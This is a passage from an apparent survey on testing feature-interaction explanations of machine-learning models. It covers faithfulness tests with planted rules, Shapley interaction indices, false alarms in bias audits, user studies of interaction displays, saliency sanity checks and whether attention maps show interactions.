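The results also call for caution because average relative rank fell as sentences got longer and correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's judgement of whether a sentence was acceptable. A word's parent is also often next to it, so a rule that ranked nearby words highest would probably beat the chance score of 0.5 without using the model.

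Nobody has shown how to transfer a guarantee of faithfulness from a small controlled task to a large model, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the Attribution Generalisation problem. They also warn against concluding that small tests can never be predictive. If a method cannot find the only interaction in a five-symbol string, there is little reason to trust it on a paragraph, though success on the string is much weaker evidence that the method can be trusted there.

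### Rules planted in the prompt

Planting a known rule in a larger model can narrow the gap. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) did this with decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The inputs were routine clinical notes containing code words such as "saffron". The question sent with each note included an instruction to classify the case as an emergency if the note contained a particular word (a single trigger), at least one of two or three words (OR), or both of two words (AND).

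Because the rule came from an instruction rather than training, Delaunay first checked whether the models followed it. The two smallest often did not. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the instructions in 85% to 96% of cases overall, but they also tended to react to words such as "velvetwood" when the code word was "velvet", so the rule they applied differed slightly from the one in the instruction. Delaunay explained only cases in which the model had followed the rule.

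For each note, he took the five words with the largest Shapley values, queried the model on all 32 subsets of them, and calculated the Shapley interaction index for every pair. A rule counted as recovered if the code words stood out from the other pairs and had the right sign, positive for AND and negative for OR. He did this once with probabilities and once with log-odds, pooling the results from six models:

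| Planted rule | Recovered from probabilities | Recovered from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| OR, two words | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| OR, three words | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| AND, two words | 100% | 91.1% |

With an OR rule, a single code word pushes the probability close to 1, so the differences between pairs are small, and log-odds make them larger. With an AND rule, most of the 32 queries give probabilities near 0, and log-odds magnify small, meaningless differences among them. The sign of the interaction was right in at least 96% of cases on either scale, so most errors were about which words interact rather than the sign.

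A method that needs less computation, because it only removes words from the full note, recovered 79% of the two-word OR rules from probabilities but only 20% of the three-word ones. If a note contains three sufficient words, removing any two leaves the third, which still triggers the rule, so the leftover interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Delaunay also tried an estimator modelled on Archipelago's first step, which detects interactions, and it did nearly as well as the Shapley interaction index. Since this step can work well on other tasks, Archipelago's poor results on brackets may come from how it groups and scores symbols.

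These rates are high, but they come from tests with short notes, obvious code words and only 9 to 24 distinct notes per rule. The advantage of log-odds for OR rules also disappeared when Delaunay repeated the test on Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model with the same underlying network as one of the decision models. So even a simple result, such as which output scale works better, may not hold for a closely related model.

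Delaunay then tested whether the pair scores helped someone predict a model's decisions. He used four other models as simulators instead of people. Each simulator predicted the output of a small decision model, Tev1-0.8B, on 55 notes. For each note, the simulator received the text and a summary of the explanation, but not the rule. The table shows the share of correct predictions with explanations computed from log-odds.

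| Simulator | No explanation | Single-word scores | Single-word scores and pair signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.982 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.745 | 0.800 | 0.964 |
| Gemma4-8B | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.836 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.800 |

For Gemma4-31B, the rise from 0.800 to 0.982 comes from ten more correct predictions, on the ten notes that contained just one of the two words an AND rule requires. The simulator had previously gotten all ten wrong. Single-word scores had not helped because they look the same for AND and OR. The gain is what one would expect if the simulator understood the signs, but it is based on only ten notes.

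Tev1-4B received the same information but predicted no better than it did without an explanation. The pair signs were equally accurate for every simulator, so a failure to predict better may only mean that the reader could not use the explanation, and is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

### What a known rule leaves open

The sign of a pair score separates AND from OR only under some conditions. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares an OR rule when both inputs are high with an AND rule when only the first is high. If each input is high half of the time and absent features take values from the data, the leftovers are

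OR, both high: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25

AND, only the first high: 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

In the OR case each input makes the other unnecessary, while in the AND case the low input stops the high one from having an effect. A network plot would show the same blue line for both. Oh tried to identify such cases from the pair score and the first feature's own score, but this never distinguished the two. Adding the combined effect of all the other features allowed each to be identified correctly about three quarters of the time. The problem did not arise in Delaunay's notes because the code words were present in the note and absent from the baseline.

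Oh's main contribution to testing was to run every experiment twice, first on the formula that generated the data and then on models fitted to that data. Errors on the formula must come from the explanation method, while any extra errors on the fitted models may come from what those models learned. The formulas had eight features and included sums, products, an exclusive-or and a three-way product. Oh selected as many top-scoring pairs as the formula had interacting pairs, then measured what share of them were true interactions.

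For individual predictions, k-SII scored 1.00 on the formulas and 0.94 to 0.95 on the fitted models. The H-statistic, a global score, was perfect on the formulas and on random forests, but fell to 0.54 on boosted trees and 0.15 on neural networks, although the data came from the same formulas. One likely reason is the H-statistic's known weakness on nearly flat heatmaps. A developer who validated the H-statistic only on random forests would have wrongly expected it to work on a neural network.

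Even complete knowledge of the rule may not settle the right score. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study a rule whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. If any input is unknown, the other two give no information about the output. They prove that when the triple has its own score, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4. Small networks trained on the rule showed the same pattern.

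The nonzero pair scores are correct averages, so Aghilar and colleagues are too harsh in treating them as artefacts. The leftover for two of the inputs is ½ or −½ when the third keeps its value and zero when the third is averaged out, and the index gives the mean. But the network plot would show three lines, which look like separate pairwise interactions, as with the four-feature AND. Which group of methods fails the test would depend on whether the tester accepted only the pairs or only the triple as the right answer.

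### False alarms

Average relative rank also cannot measure how often a method detects an interaction that isn't there, because some pair always ranks first, even in a model with no interactions. Oh's additive formula has no interactions, and k-SII correctly gave every pair a score of zero on it. On models fitted to data from that formula, k-SII's largest false scores were about 1% to 4% of the typical variation in the output.

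*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested false alarms on a much larger scale. It studies audits that check whether language models treat people with two identity attributes differently from what each attribute alone would predict. Many of these audits flag a combination if the model's answers about it differ more from those about a reference group than its answers about either attribute alone do. Suppose one attribute raises a model's anxiety ratings by 3 points, another raises its depression ratings by 4, and the effects simply add. A person with both is 5 points from the reference, by Pythagoras, so the audit flags an interaction where there is none.

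To measure how often the usual criterion reports interactions that don't exist, Rahul and colleagues took language models' real answers about invented people and rebuilt them so that each attribute kept its own effect but no two attributes interacted. Across 150 such datasets, each with 738 combinations, the usual criterion raised an average of 66.1 false alarms per dataset. Their own method, which fits an additive model to all the attributes and tests how far each combination departs from the model's prediction, raised an average of 0.09. When they then planted interactions of known size, their method found 84% of them, while the usual criterion found 32%, even with a better statistical test.

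Because the answers come from real language models, the single-attribute effects and the noise are more realistic than in an invented formula. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the answers to whole points on a questionnaire scale, the rounding created small interactions, and their method raised at least one false alarm in 20% of the datasets, compared with at least 73% for every other published method they tried. A smoother simulation would have missed this weakness.

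## What people read from interaction displays

Delaunay's simulators were language models, but *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a study with people. The 25 participants answered questions about a model of bicycle rentals, first from curves and then from heatmaps. They got 54% right with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The same paper presents the type of model that produces the curves.

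Studies of readers measure at least four things, which the network plot for the OR lender can illustrate. The plot has two dots with a value of 1, joined by a line with a value of −1. Reading accuracy is whether people can report what the plot shows, such as the value of the line. Simulatability is whether they can predict the model's output, for instance that paying off the debts alone would leave the penalty unchanged. Decision quality is whether they then act better, for instance by advising the applicant to fix both problems. Satisfaction is how clear or useful they say the plot is.

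Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sorts the measures slightly differently, into people's perceptions of the AI, their experience of using it and their performance on a task. He points out that studies with similar goals often measure different things. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results across trust, usability, understanding and task performance. None of these measures checks whether a display is accurate, even when people read it correctly.

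### Conditional curves instead of heatmaps

In a GA²M of the bicycle data, the effect of the hour on rentals is spread over one curve and seven heatmaps. A conditionally additive local model, or CALM, has only one plot per feature, but the plot can contain several curves:

g(prediction) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ,ᵣ(xᵢ)

Here r is the region that a case falls into because of its other features. In the simplest version, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve is at +246 rentals and the day-off curve is at −122. Moving from 8 to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off. In the GA²M, the same move lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 on most working days, because the hour also interacts with other features. A question about the GA²M has one exact answer only if it also specifies the values of those features.

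To build a CALM, the researchers train a black-box model and group its ICE curves with decision trees, much as REPID does. They keep the groupings that help most to reproduce the black box's predictions, then fit the final curves to the data. The CALM is a separate model, so its curves describe its own predictions, which may differ from those of the black box.

CALM can also show some interactions that a heatmap can't, such as a separate curve for working days in the second year. In a simulation where the signs of two features determined the effect of a third, CALM explained 99% of the variation in the target, compared with 71% for the GA²M. The GA²M did slightly better on a smooth interaction between two features, 97% to 96%. Among 14 real datasets with numerical targets, the GA²M was clearly more accurate on eight and CALM on one, so CALM's simpler plots often come with somewhat lower accuracy.

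Temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 and another from 7 onwards, so moving the hour past that point also changes the contribution of temperature. The hour's curve does not include this change, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals. A dotted vertical line marks where the change happens and an arrow shows its direction, but a reader who overlooks the line could be badly wrong.

The height of a curve is also less certain than it looks, because an analyst can shift constants between a CALM's plots without changing any prediction, much as in a GA²M. The +246 for 8 am is therefore only one of many possible values, but the drop of 353 between 8 and 10 am is the same for all of them. The researchers leave identifiability to future work.

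### The 25 participants

The participants ranged from novices to experts in machine learning, and all used both displays. They first read instructions to choose the curve whose condition applies, read its height, and check whether a change crosses a dotted line. For one feature of an artificial model, for example, they had to use the blue curve if x₃ was positive and the orange one otherwise. Across five warm-up questions on that model, 83.2% of their answers were correct.

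The tasks were to estimate a feature's contribution for a given input and to work out how the prediction changes when a feature changes. The comparison with the GA²M rests on two multiple-choice questions, both about changing the hour. One asked how long the hour takes to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Correct with CALM | Correct with the GA²M |
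|---|---|---|
| Time needed to lower the prediction by 50 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Other question | 17 of 25 (68%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Both questions, all participants | 27 of 50 (54%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Both questions, 13 advanced or expert participants | 17 of 26 (65.4%) | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |
| Both questions, other 12 participants | 10 of 24 (42%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |

With CALM, a reader can answer the first question by following one curve until it has dropped by 50, as long as the curve crosses no dotted line. With the GA²M, the reader has to add the main curve to the matching row of each heatmap, hour by hour, and estimate the heatmap values from their colours. Three correct answers out of 25 is no better than guessing among five options.

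Nearly all of the advantage came from the advanced participants, who gave nine more correct answers with CALM, while the other 12 gave only one more. The researchers rightly emphasise that even people used to heatmaps did better with the curves. But the figures provide almost no evidence that the curves helped less experienced readers, who might seem to need a simpler display most.

Everyone saw CALM first, and the GA²M appeared only with the bicycle data. Participants had practised with curves on an easier model before the comparison, and they may have been tired when they reached the heatmaps. But the order could also have helped the GA²M, because participants knew the rental data by then. The researchers acknowledge that they did not counterbalance the order or the complexity of the datasets. Giving half the participants the heatmaps first would have separated the effect of the display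 from that of the order.

Participants also rated CALM as easier to use and felt more confident with it, although they still got almost half of the bicycle questions wrong. Two questions about one feature are too few to show that conditional curves are generally easier to read. Increasing the number of curves for the hour from two to four and then eight reduced the model's typical error from 74 rentals to 62 and then 57. The researchers think people can read two curves at a glance but not eight, which is plausible but untested because the user study did not vary the number of curves.

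### Answers that the picture does not contain

People sometimes misread a display by trying to get information from it that it doesn't contain. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants looked at feature importance bars, ICE curves and a counterfactual explanation, which shows what changes would lead to a different outcome. They generally read each display correctly, but when a question went beyond what it showed, they often invented a rule for answering it, such as judging a feature's importance by the appearance of its ICE curves.

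Suppose a model's output is 5x₁ and an applicant's x₁ is exactly average. The applicant's ICE curve for x₁ is steep, but the Shapley value of x₁ is zero. The curve shows how the output would change if x₁ changed, while the Shapley value depends on how far the applicant's actual x₁ is from the average.

Giving participants more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably stop them from drawing conclusions the display did not support. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that detects when a question goes beyond the current display, explains why, and provides a display that can be used to answer it. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions from both importance bars and ICE curves. Testing people only on what a display shows would miss this kind of error.

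### What a handful of experts can show

Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts. The tool explains the prediction for one case by averaging predictions over similar real cases. After a guided introduction using the bicycle data, the experts worked on their own with a model of diabetes risk, thinking aloud as they went. They gave the tool an average of 82 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. On a separate scale, they agreed that the explanations were satisfying, sufficiently detailed and useful for their goals.

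Yet all five experts struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions. It shows the interaction as the gap between a dotted line and the newest curve. Three eventually felt they understood it. Kleinau and colleagues conclude that the view may need a major redesign or a longer tutorial.

The experts answered questions about the diabetes model, but Kleinau and colleagues don't report how many answers were right. The score of 82 is therefore evidence only of satisfaction, and it came from people who had trouble with the one view that isolates interactions. Five people are enough to discover a problem like this. If a difficulty affects a third of users, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five will run into it. But five people are too few to measure how common the problem is. Even if all five have it, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about half.

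A better tutorial would help users read the display but wouldn't change what it shows. As in the earlier lending example, this view can show an interaction that the model lacks, and even a well-trained user who reads it correctly would then be wrong about the model.

In an even smaller evaluation from October 2026, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (*XALIGN*) interviewed two visualisation experts and a specialist in weather data about a display for random forests. Each feature has a row of coloured cells, one for each range of values, and the colour shows how strongly values in that range push towards a class. Squares on top of the cells show how many of the forest's decision rules use that range. A second or third panel repeats the cells with another method of scoring features.

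All three experts strongly agreed that they would use the display for other datasets, and all agreed that they could tell which features drove the prediction. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The participants named feature interactions as a gap. The display has a separate row for each feature, so it has no place to show a joint effect. The weather specialist also found it hard to connect the squares with the colours. A large square can appear on a pale cell because many rules may use a range without changing the predictions much.

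The answers to these questions differed, which shows why satisfaction needs more than one item. An average over the whole questionnaire would have hidden the doubt in the answers to the question closest to understanding. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used a larger sample of ten novices and ten experts, who generated and interpreted PD plots and feature-importance charts, but it again aimed to assess usability and satisfaction.

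### Predicting an image classifier

The clearest gain in simulatability comes from earlier work on images. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) introduced structured attention graphs, which show how combinations of image patches affect a classifier's confidence. The method divides the image into 49 patches and searches for small sets that keep at least 90% of the original confidence when everything else is hidden. The graph shows up to three such sets at the top and, below each one, how confidence changes as patches are removed one at a time.

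The patches within a set combine like an AND, and the sets are alternatives, like an OR. A person looking at the graph might see that a classifier recognises a dog from its ears and nose together, or from its eyes and mouth together. An ordinary heatmap gives each patch a single colour, so it can't show which patches must appear together and which can replace each other.

Sixty students were split into three groups, one for the graphs and one for each of two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS. For each of ten images, participants saw two versions with different parts hidden and predicted which would give the classifier more confidence in its original label. Guessing would average five correct answers. Participants with the graphs averaged 8.6, while those with heatmaps averaged 5.3 and 5.4. The graph group was also more confident when right than when wrong, while the heatmap groups were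 about equally confident either way.

This is strong evidence that the graphs helped with this task, but the task suits them unusually well. The task was about what happens when patches are missing, which is what the graph records. Participants could click on an option to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it, so they could look up a similar case instead of reasoning about the classifier. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the same group, reports that the test used images with several sufficient sets of patches. Only about 30% of the images the group searched had more than one such set, even when the sets could share a patch. For the rest, a heatmap may be less misleading.

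The retrospective also reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% without an explanation to 86%, but participants took 70% longer to answer. With an earlier version that lacked the highlighting, they took 140% longer and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They spent most of that extra time matching the patches in the question with the patches in the graph. Adding the highlighting cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%.

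The evidence on the version without highlighting is mixed. In a follow-up with 40 new participants, the 2020 paper found that removing either the clicks or the graph structure lowered scores significantly, but the graph without clicks still did better than the heatmaps. The retrospective treats the earlier version as a failure. Both report that interaction made a large difference. The classifier and its confidence values were the same whether or not people could click, so clicking improved how well people read the picture, not how faithful it was.

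### From understanding to decisions

A better understanding of the model may still not lead to better decisions. One step toward better decisions is being able to judge whether a model's predictions are right. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) tested this with 30 data science practitioners, many of them students. The model predicted acute kidney injury in hospital patients with COVID-19, and the researchers chose 12 patients, half of whom the model had classified wrongly.

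Participants saw the explanations for each patient in three steps and could change their answer after each step. The first step showed a chart that divides the prediction among the features, the second added an ICE curve for the most important feature, and the third added Shapley values and another ICE curve.

| Explanations so far | Correct judgements | "Definitely" yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| One chart | 52.2% | 23.1% |
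| With one ICE curve | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| With Shapley values and a second ICE curve | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first ICE curve, while confidence kept rising at about the same rate. Part of the improvement also came from the scoring, because "I don't know" counted as incorrect and those answers fell from 12.8% to 5.2%. Excluding them, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%, a gain of 9 or 10 points instead of 13.6.

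Even that gain may not be due to the explanations alone, because the same people judged each patient three times and there was no control group that just looked at the first chart again. More information also made some judgements worse. For one patient, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 53% with the first ICE curve, then fell to 33% with the last two charts. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of dealing with so many explanations. Baniecki and colleagues did not test a display of interactions directly, but an analyst who compares several ICE curves faces the same burden.

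*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) compared people's estimates of age from photographs with the true ages. On their own, people were off by an average of 10.0 years, and the model was off by 8.5. Seeing the model's prediction reduced people's error by 1.8 years. Seeing an explanation of the individual image without the prediction had only a small effect that was not statistically significant. A general guide to the model, also without the prediction, reduced the error by 1.2 years. These explanations did not show interactions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about interaction displays. It does show the value of testing explanations without the prediction, since people who see the prediction may improve just by copying it.

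*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018) offers one of the few tests of the decisions people make using a display that shows how words combine. Its method scores each word, then merges words into phrases and scores each phrase. In one film review, the phrase "a great ensemble cast" had a positive score and a longer phrase about the film's ordinariness had a negative one. When the method joined the two phrases, the score became positive, which showed that the model's mistake was in how it combined them. The paper's scores use the network's internal calculations, but the same merging procedure works with any method that can score a group of words.

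Eleven graduate students compared explanations from two versions of a model and tried to identify the more accurate version. The researchers had made the other version less accurate by scrambling some of its weights. On film reviews, students did better than chance with the hierarchical display and with the same kind of score shown without a hierarchy. The difference between those two displays was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the hierarchy helped. On photographs, students beat chance only with the hierarchical display, but its lead over the other displays was again too small to be conclusive.

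The same students also ranked the displays by how much each helped them trust the model. For both film reviews and photographs, they ranked the hierarchical display significantly higher than all the others, including the one that used the same kind of score without a hierarchy. From the rankings alone, a researcher would have concluded that the hierarchy worked. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) followed this protocol in asking people to rank its own phrase displays by trust, but those rankings don't measure whether the displays helped anyone predict the model's behavior or notice its errors.

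## When a convincing picture is taken for a faithful one

Reviewers who approve a picture because it looks right rely on the same kind of judgement as the students who ranked displays by trust. The argument against doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers tend to accept a display that fits their expectations.
2. A display can fit their expectations without fitting the model.
3. Acceptance alone is therefore weak evidence that a display is faithful.

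A reader's acceptance of a display is weaker evidence that the display is faithful when readers accept unfaithful displays more often. Suppose half of the displays a reviewer sees are faithful, and she accepts 90% of those and 80% of the others. An accepted display then has a 53% chance of being faithful, barely above the 50% chance it had before she looked. If she accepted only 10% of the unfaithful ones, the chance would be 90%. Showing that acceptance is weak evidence therefore requires showing that readers often accept unfaithful displays, not just that they sometimes can.

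One reason to expect this is that designers who keep whatever readers find convincing will end up with convincing displays, faithful or not. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Healthy skepticism in AI* that research on visual explanations has long aimed to increase trust, partly on the assumption that people would be reluctant to use AI. Their article is a viewpoint based on their own projects. In one, clinicians unconditionally trusted a model's predictions, including some that the developers knew were wrong.

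### If the model is accurate

A defender of expert review could reply that an accurate model has learned real patterns, many of which experts already know, so a picture that fits expert knowledge will usually fit the model too.

This is often true, but it doesn't help much. Suppose a medical model has learned 100 interactions, of which 95 agree with the textbooks and 5 are mistakes from faulty records. A program that ignored the model and always drew the textbook interaction would match the model 95% of the time, and specialists would approve all 100 pictures. But it would miss all five mistakes, the only interactions that needed correcting. Faithful pictures of those five would have looked wrong to the specialists. The 95% comes from the model's accuracy, so the specialists could have relied on it without seeing any pictures.

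Accuracy is also weaker evidence about a model's interactions than about its predictions. In the earlier example, x₁² matched x₁·x₂ on every real case, so accuracy on those cases could not show which one the model computed. An expert who expects an interaction would approve the heatmap of x₁·x₂ even if the model computed x₁².

### Pictures that outlast the model

Some methods produce displays that barely depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that colour each pixel of an image by its importance to a neural network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, until nothing it had learned was left. The maps from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, barely changed on any of the networks or datasets tested. Maps from GradCAM and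 maps of the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, did change.

Two other methods produced maps of a bird photograph that still showed the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values in those maps lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as randomisation began. These methods roughly multiply each slope by the pixel's value, so the shape of the input shows through whatever the slopes are. A display of interactions with the same fault would be especially misleading, because the sign of a pair score distinguishes AND from OR.

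Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. An edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, produced pictures much like those of the methods that failed. The researchers warn that confirmation bias may lead someone who sees an object's outline highlighted to take it as the reason for the prediction.

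In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of images confounds the test. In an image of a single digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so even a random network might reasonably produce a map of the digit. They designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, a network had to label an espresso and ignore the baboon beside it. Guided Backprop passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one.

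Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods, though they agree that an explanation must depend on the model. Their experiments are a good reason not to dismiss Guided Backprop altogether. Visual inspection is still an unreliable way to judge faithfulness, because on ordinary images the maps of a trained network and a random one can look equally convincing.

### What data scientists accept

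For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted income from census records. Each used either SHAP plots or the curves of a generalised additive model. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the plots.

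Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The spike was faithful to the model, which had learned it, but most participants didn't use the plot to question the data.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and were just as willing to deploy the model. They seem to have blamed the model for a fault in the plots. The rearranged plots should have matched their expectations poorly, so participants accepted explanations even less selectively than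 the first premise assumes.

Few participants could explain the plots, although all had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis in plots of a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for plots of a single feature. About half didn't understand these axes at all. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

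A later experiment suggests that explanations can make answers worse. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar model. One group had no ready-made explanations, and the other four each had a different tool.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Plausible-sounding answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 59% | 20 minutes | 39% |
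| Curves of an additive model | 44% | 4 minutes | 58% |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 5 minutes | 55% |
| Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 41% | 3 minutes | 61% |
| What-If Tool (interactive) | 42% | 5 minutes | 65% |

Some of the plausible answers were correct, but many were not. The researchers argue that people with explanations settled for an answer that seemed good enough. The results are consistent with this, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pictures from that of the extra time. The group without tools also wrote more code and read more documentation.

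The paper uses an interaction to illustrate the problem. In a model of survival on the Titanic, the plot for age suggests that older passengers were less likely to survive. Someone trying to change a 37-year-old's prediction from survival to death might therefore raise the age to 70. But the prediction stays the same because this passenger was in first class, where age has a different effect.

### One model in several designs

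Changing only the design of a display can also change people's trust. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran eleven surveys with 818 people in total, 22 of whom called themselves machine-learning experts. Most of the surveys showed decisions by a model that recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw seven examples, one of which compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations.

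The researchers first compared six common displays of the unfair model. People who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice the bias. Three controlled experiments then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
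| Adding explicit values to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Redesigning the display of the unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the last experiment, one design had no axes, and the other added an ICE curve for the applicant whenever the user pointed at a feature. The design with more information made the unfair model seem less biased, and it raised trust nearly half as much as making the model fairer did. A reviewer who judged the model by how fair it looked in the picture would have been partly judging the layout.

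The effects on trust are small, and they were measured using a model with an obvious bias. Kaufman and colleagues note that seeing sex among the features may have led people to expect discrimination. The link between better comprehension and lower trust may not hold for fair models.

### What carries over to interactions

Most of these studies tested displays that treat features one at a time, such as saliency maps, SHAP plots and ICE curves. The percentages and effect sizes may be quite different for heatmaps of feature pairs or network plots.

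Pair scores are probably hard to understand too. A pair score is a difference between differences, so it is harder to explain than the scores that most of the 197 data scientists could not describe. Consistent with this, the experts who tested FINCH had trouble with the view that isolates interactions.

Expectations may work differently for interactions. Most people have some idea of how income changes with age, but few know how age and working hours should combine on a log-odds scale, so they might be more cautious. They might also invent a reason after seeing the picture, like the participant in the 2020 survey who thought it made sense for widowed people to have higher incomes because they inherit.

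It is easy to find a plausible explanation for an interaction of either sign. If a network plot shows a positive pair score for short credit histories and large debts, a loan officer can say the two warning signs reinforce each other. If the score is negative, the officer can say either one is enough to worry a lender. Both explanations sound sensible, so plausibility doesn't help in deciding whether the model combines the two signs with AND or OR.

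### Attention maps

Attention maps are a hard case because they come from inside the model and look like pictures of interactions. In a transformer, each position in a text collects information from other positions, and attention weights, which add up to 1 for each collecting position, determine how much comes from each. People often draw the weights as lines between words, so a thick line between "not" and "good" seems to show that the model combines the two.

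But a weight determines only how information is mixed, while an interaction also depends on what the network does with the mixture. Suppose a position gives a weight of ½ to each of two words, where v₁ and v₂ are 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The mixture is m = (v₁ + v₂)/2. Three ways of turning it into an output reproduce the three lenders:

| Output | Neither word | One word | Both words | Leftover |
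|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(2m − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − 2m) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The attention map is identical in all three cases. In a real transformer, the attention weights also change with the words, which can create further interactions that a map of one text doesn't show.

The published debate began with a different question, whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation and that a fair test must take the whole model into account. They proposed four tests, which included comparing learned weights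 with equal weights and measuring how much weights vary between training runs. Even when they found alternative weights, those weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that attention weights are useless, but it doesn't show that a thick line means an interaction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes that this debate was about how important each word is, and questions using attention for that when other methods exist for the purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees with feature importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention cannot serve as an explanation. However, they measured trust and reliance, not faithfulness.

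More recent evidence is mixed. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that the direct use of attention is still debated, and that some attention heads, which are separate sets of weights within a layer, follow grammatical relations. As with parse trees, agreement with grammar makes a map plausible but doesn't show what the model does with the words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments that removed heads. The heads with the highest weights were not always the most important, and some that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important.

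The best evidence for attention comes from *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026). It trained a student model to reproduce another model's translations and fed explanations of that model into the student's attention mechanism. Attention weights and a method called Value Zeroing helped the student most, ahead of gradient methods and a form of SHAP. The weights therefore contain information about the model's behaviour. But the test may favour explanations that already have the form of attention weights, and it doesn't check whether particular pairs of words interact.

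An analyst can treat a thick line between two words as a suggestion that they interact, and check it by querying the model with four versions of the text: the full text, the text without the first word, the text without the second, and the text without both.

### Safeguards for reviewers

Most people who see a finished picture won't investigate it. In one project that Marai and colleagues describe, the people who helped build a medical model liked a gallery of similar patients, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value. The analyst who makes the picture and the reviewer who approves it therefore have to do most of the checking.

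**Data support and uncertainty.** A heatmap should show which cells contain real cases. Shading the empty ones would have warned readers about the region where Apley's decision tree extrapolated badly. The heatmap should also show how much retraining the model changes the pattern. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, train two models on separate parts of the data, remove the main effects from each PD heatmap, and measure how much of the first model's pattern reappears in the second.

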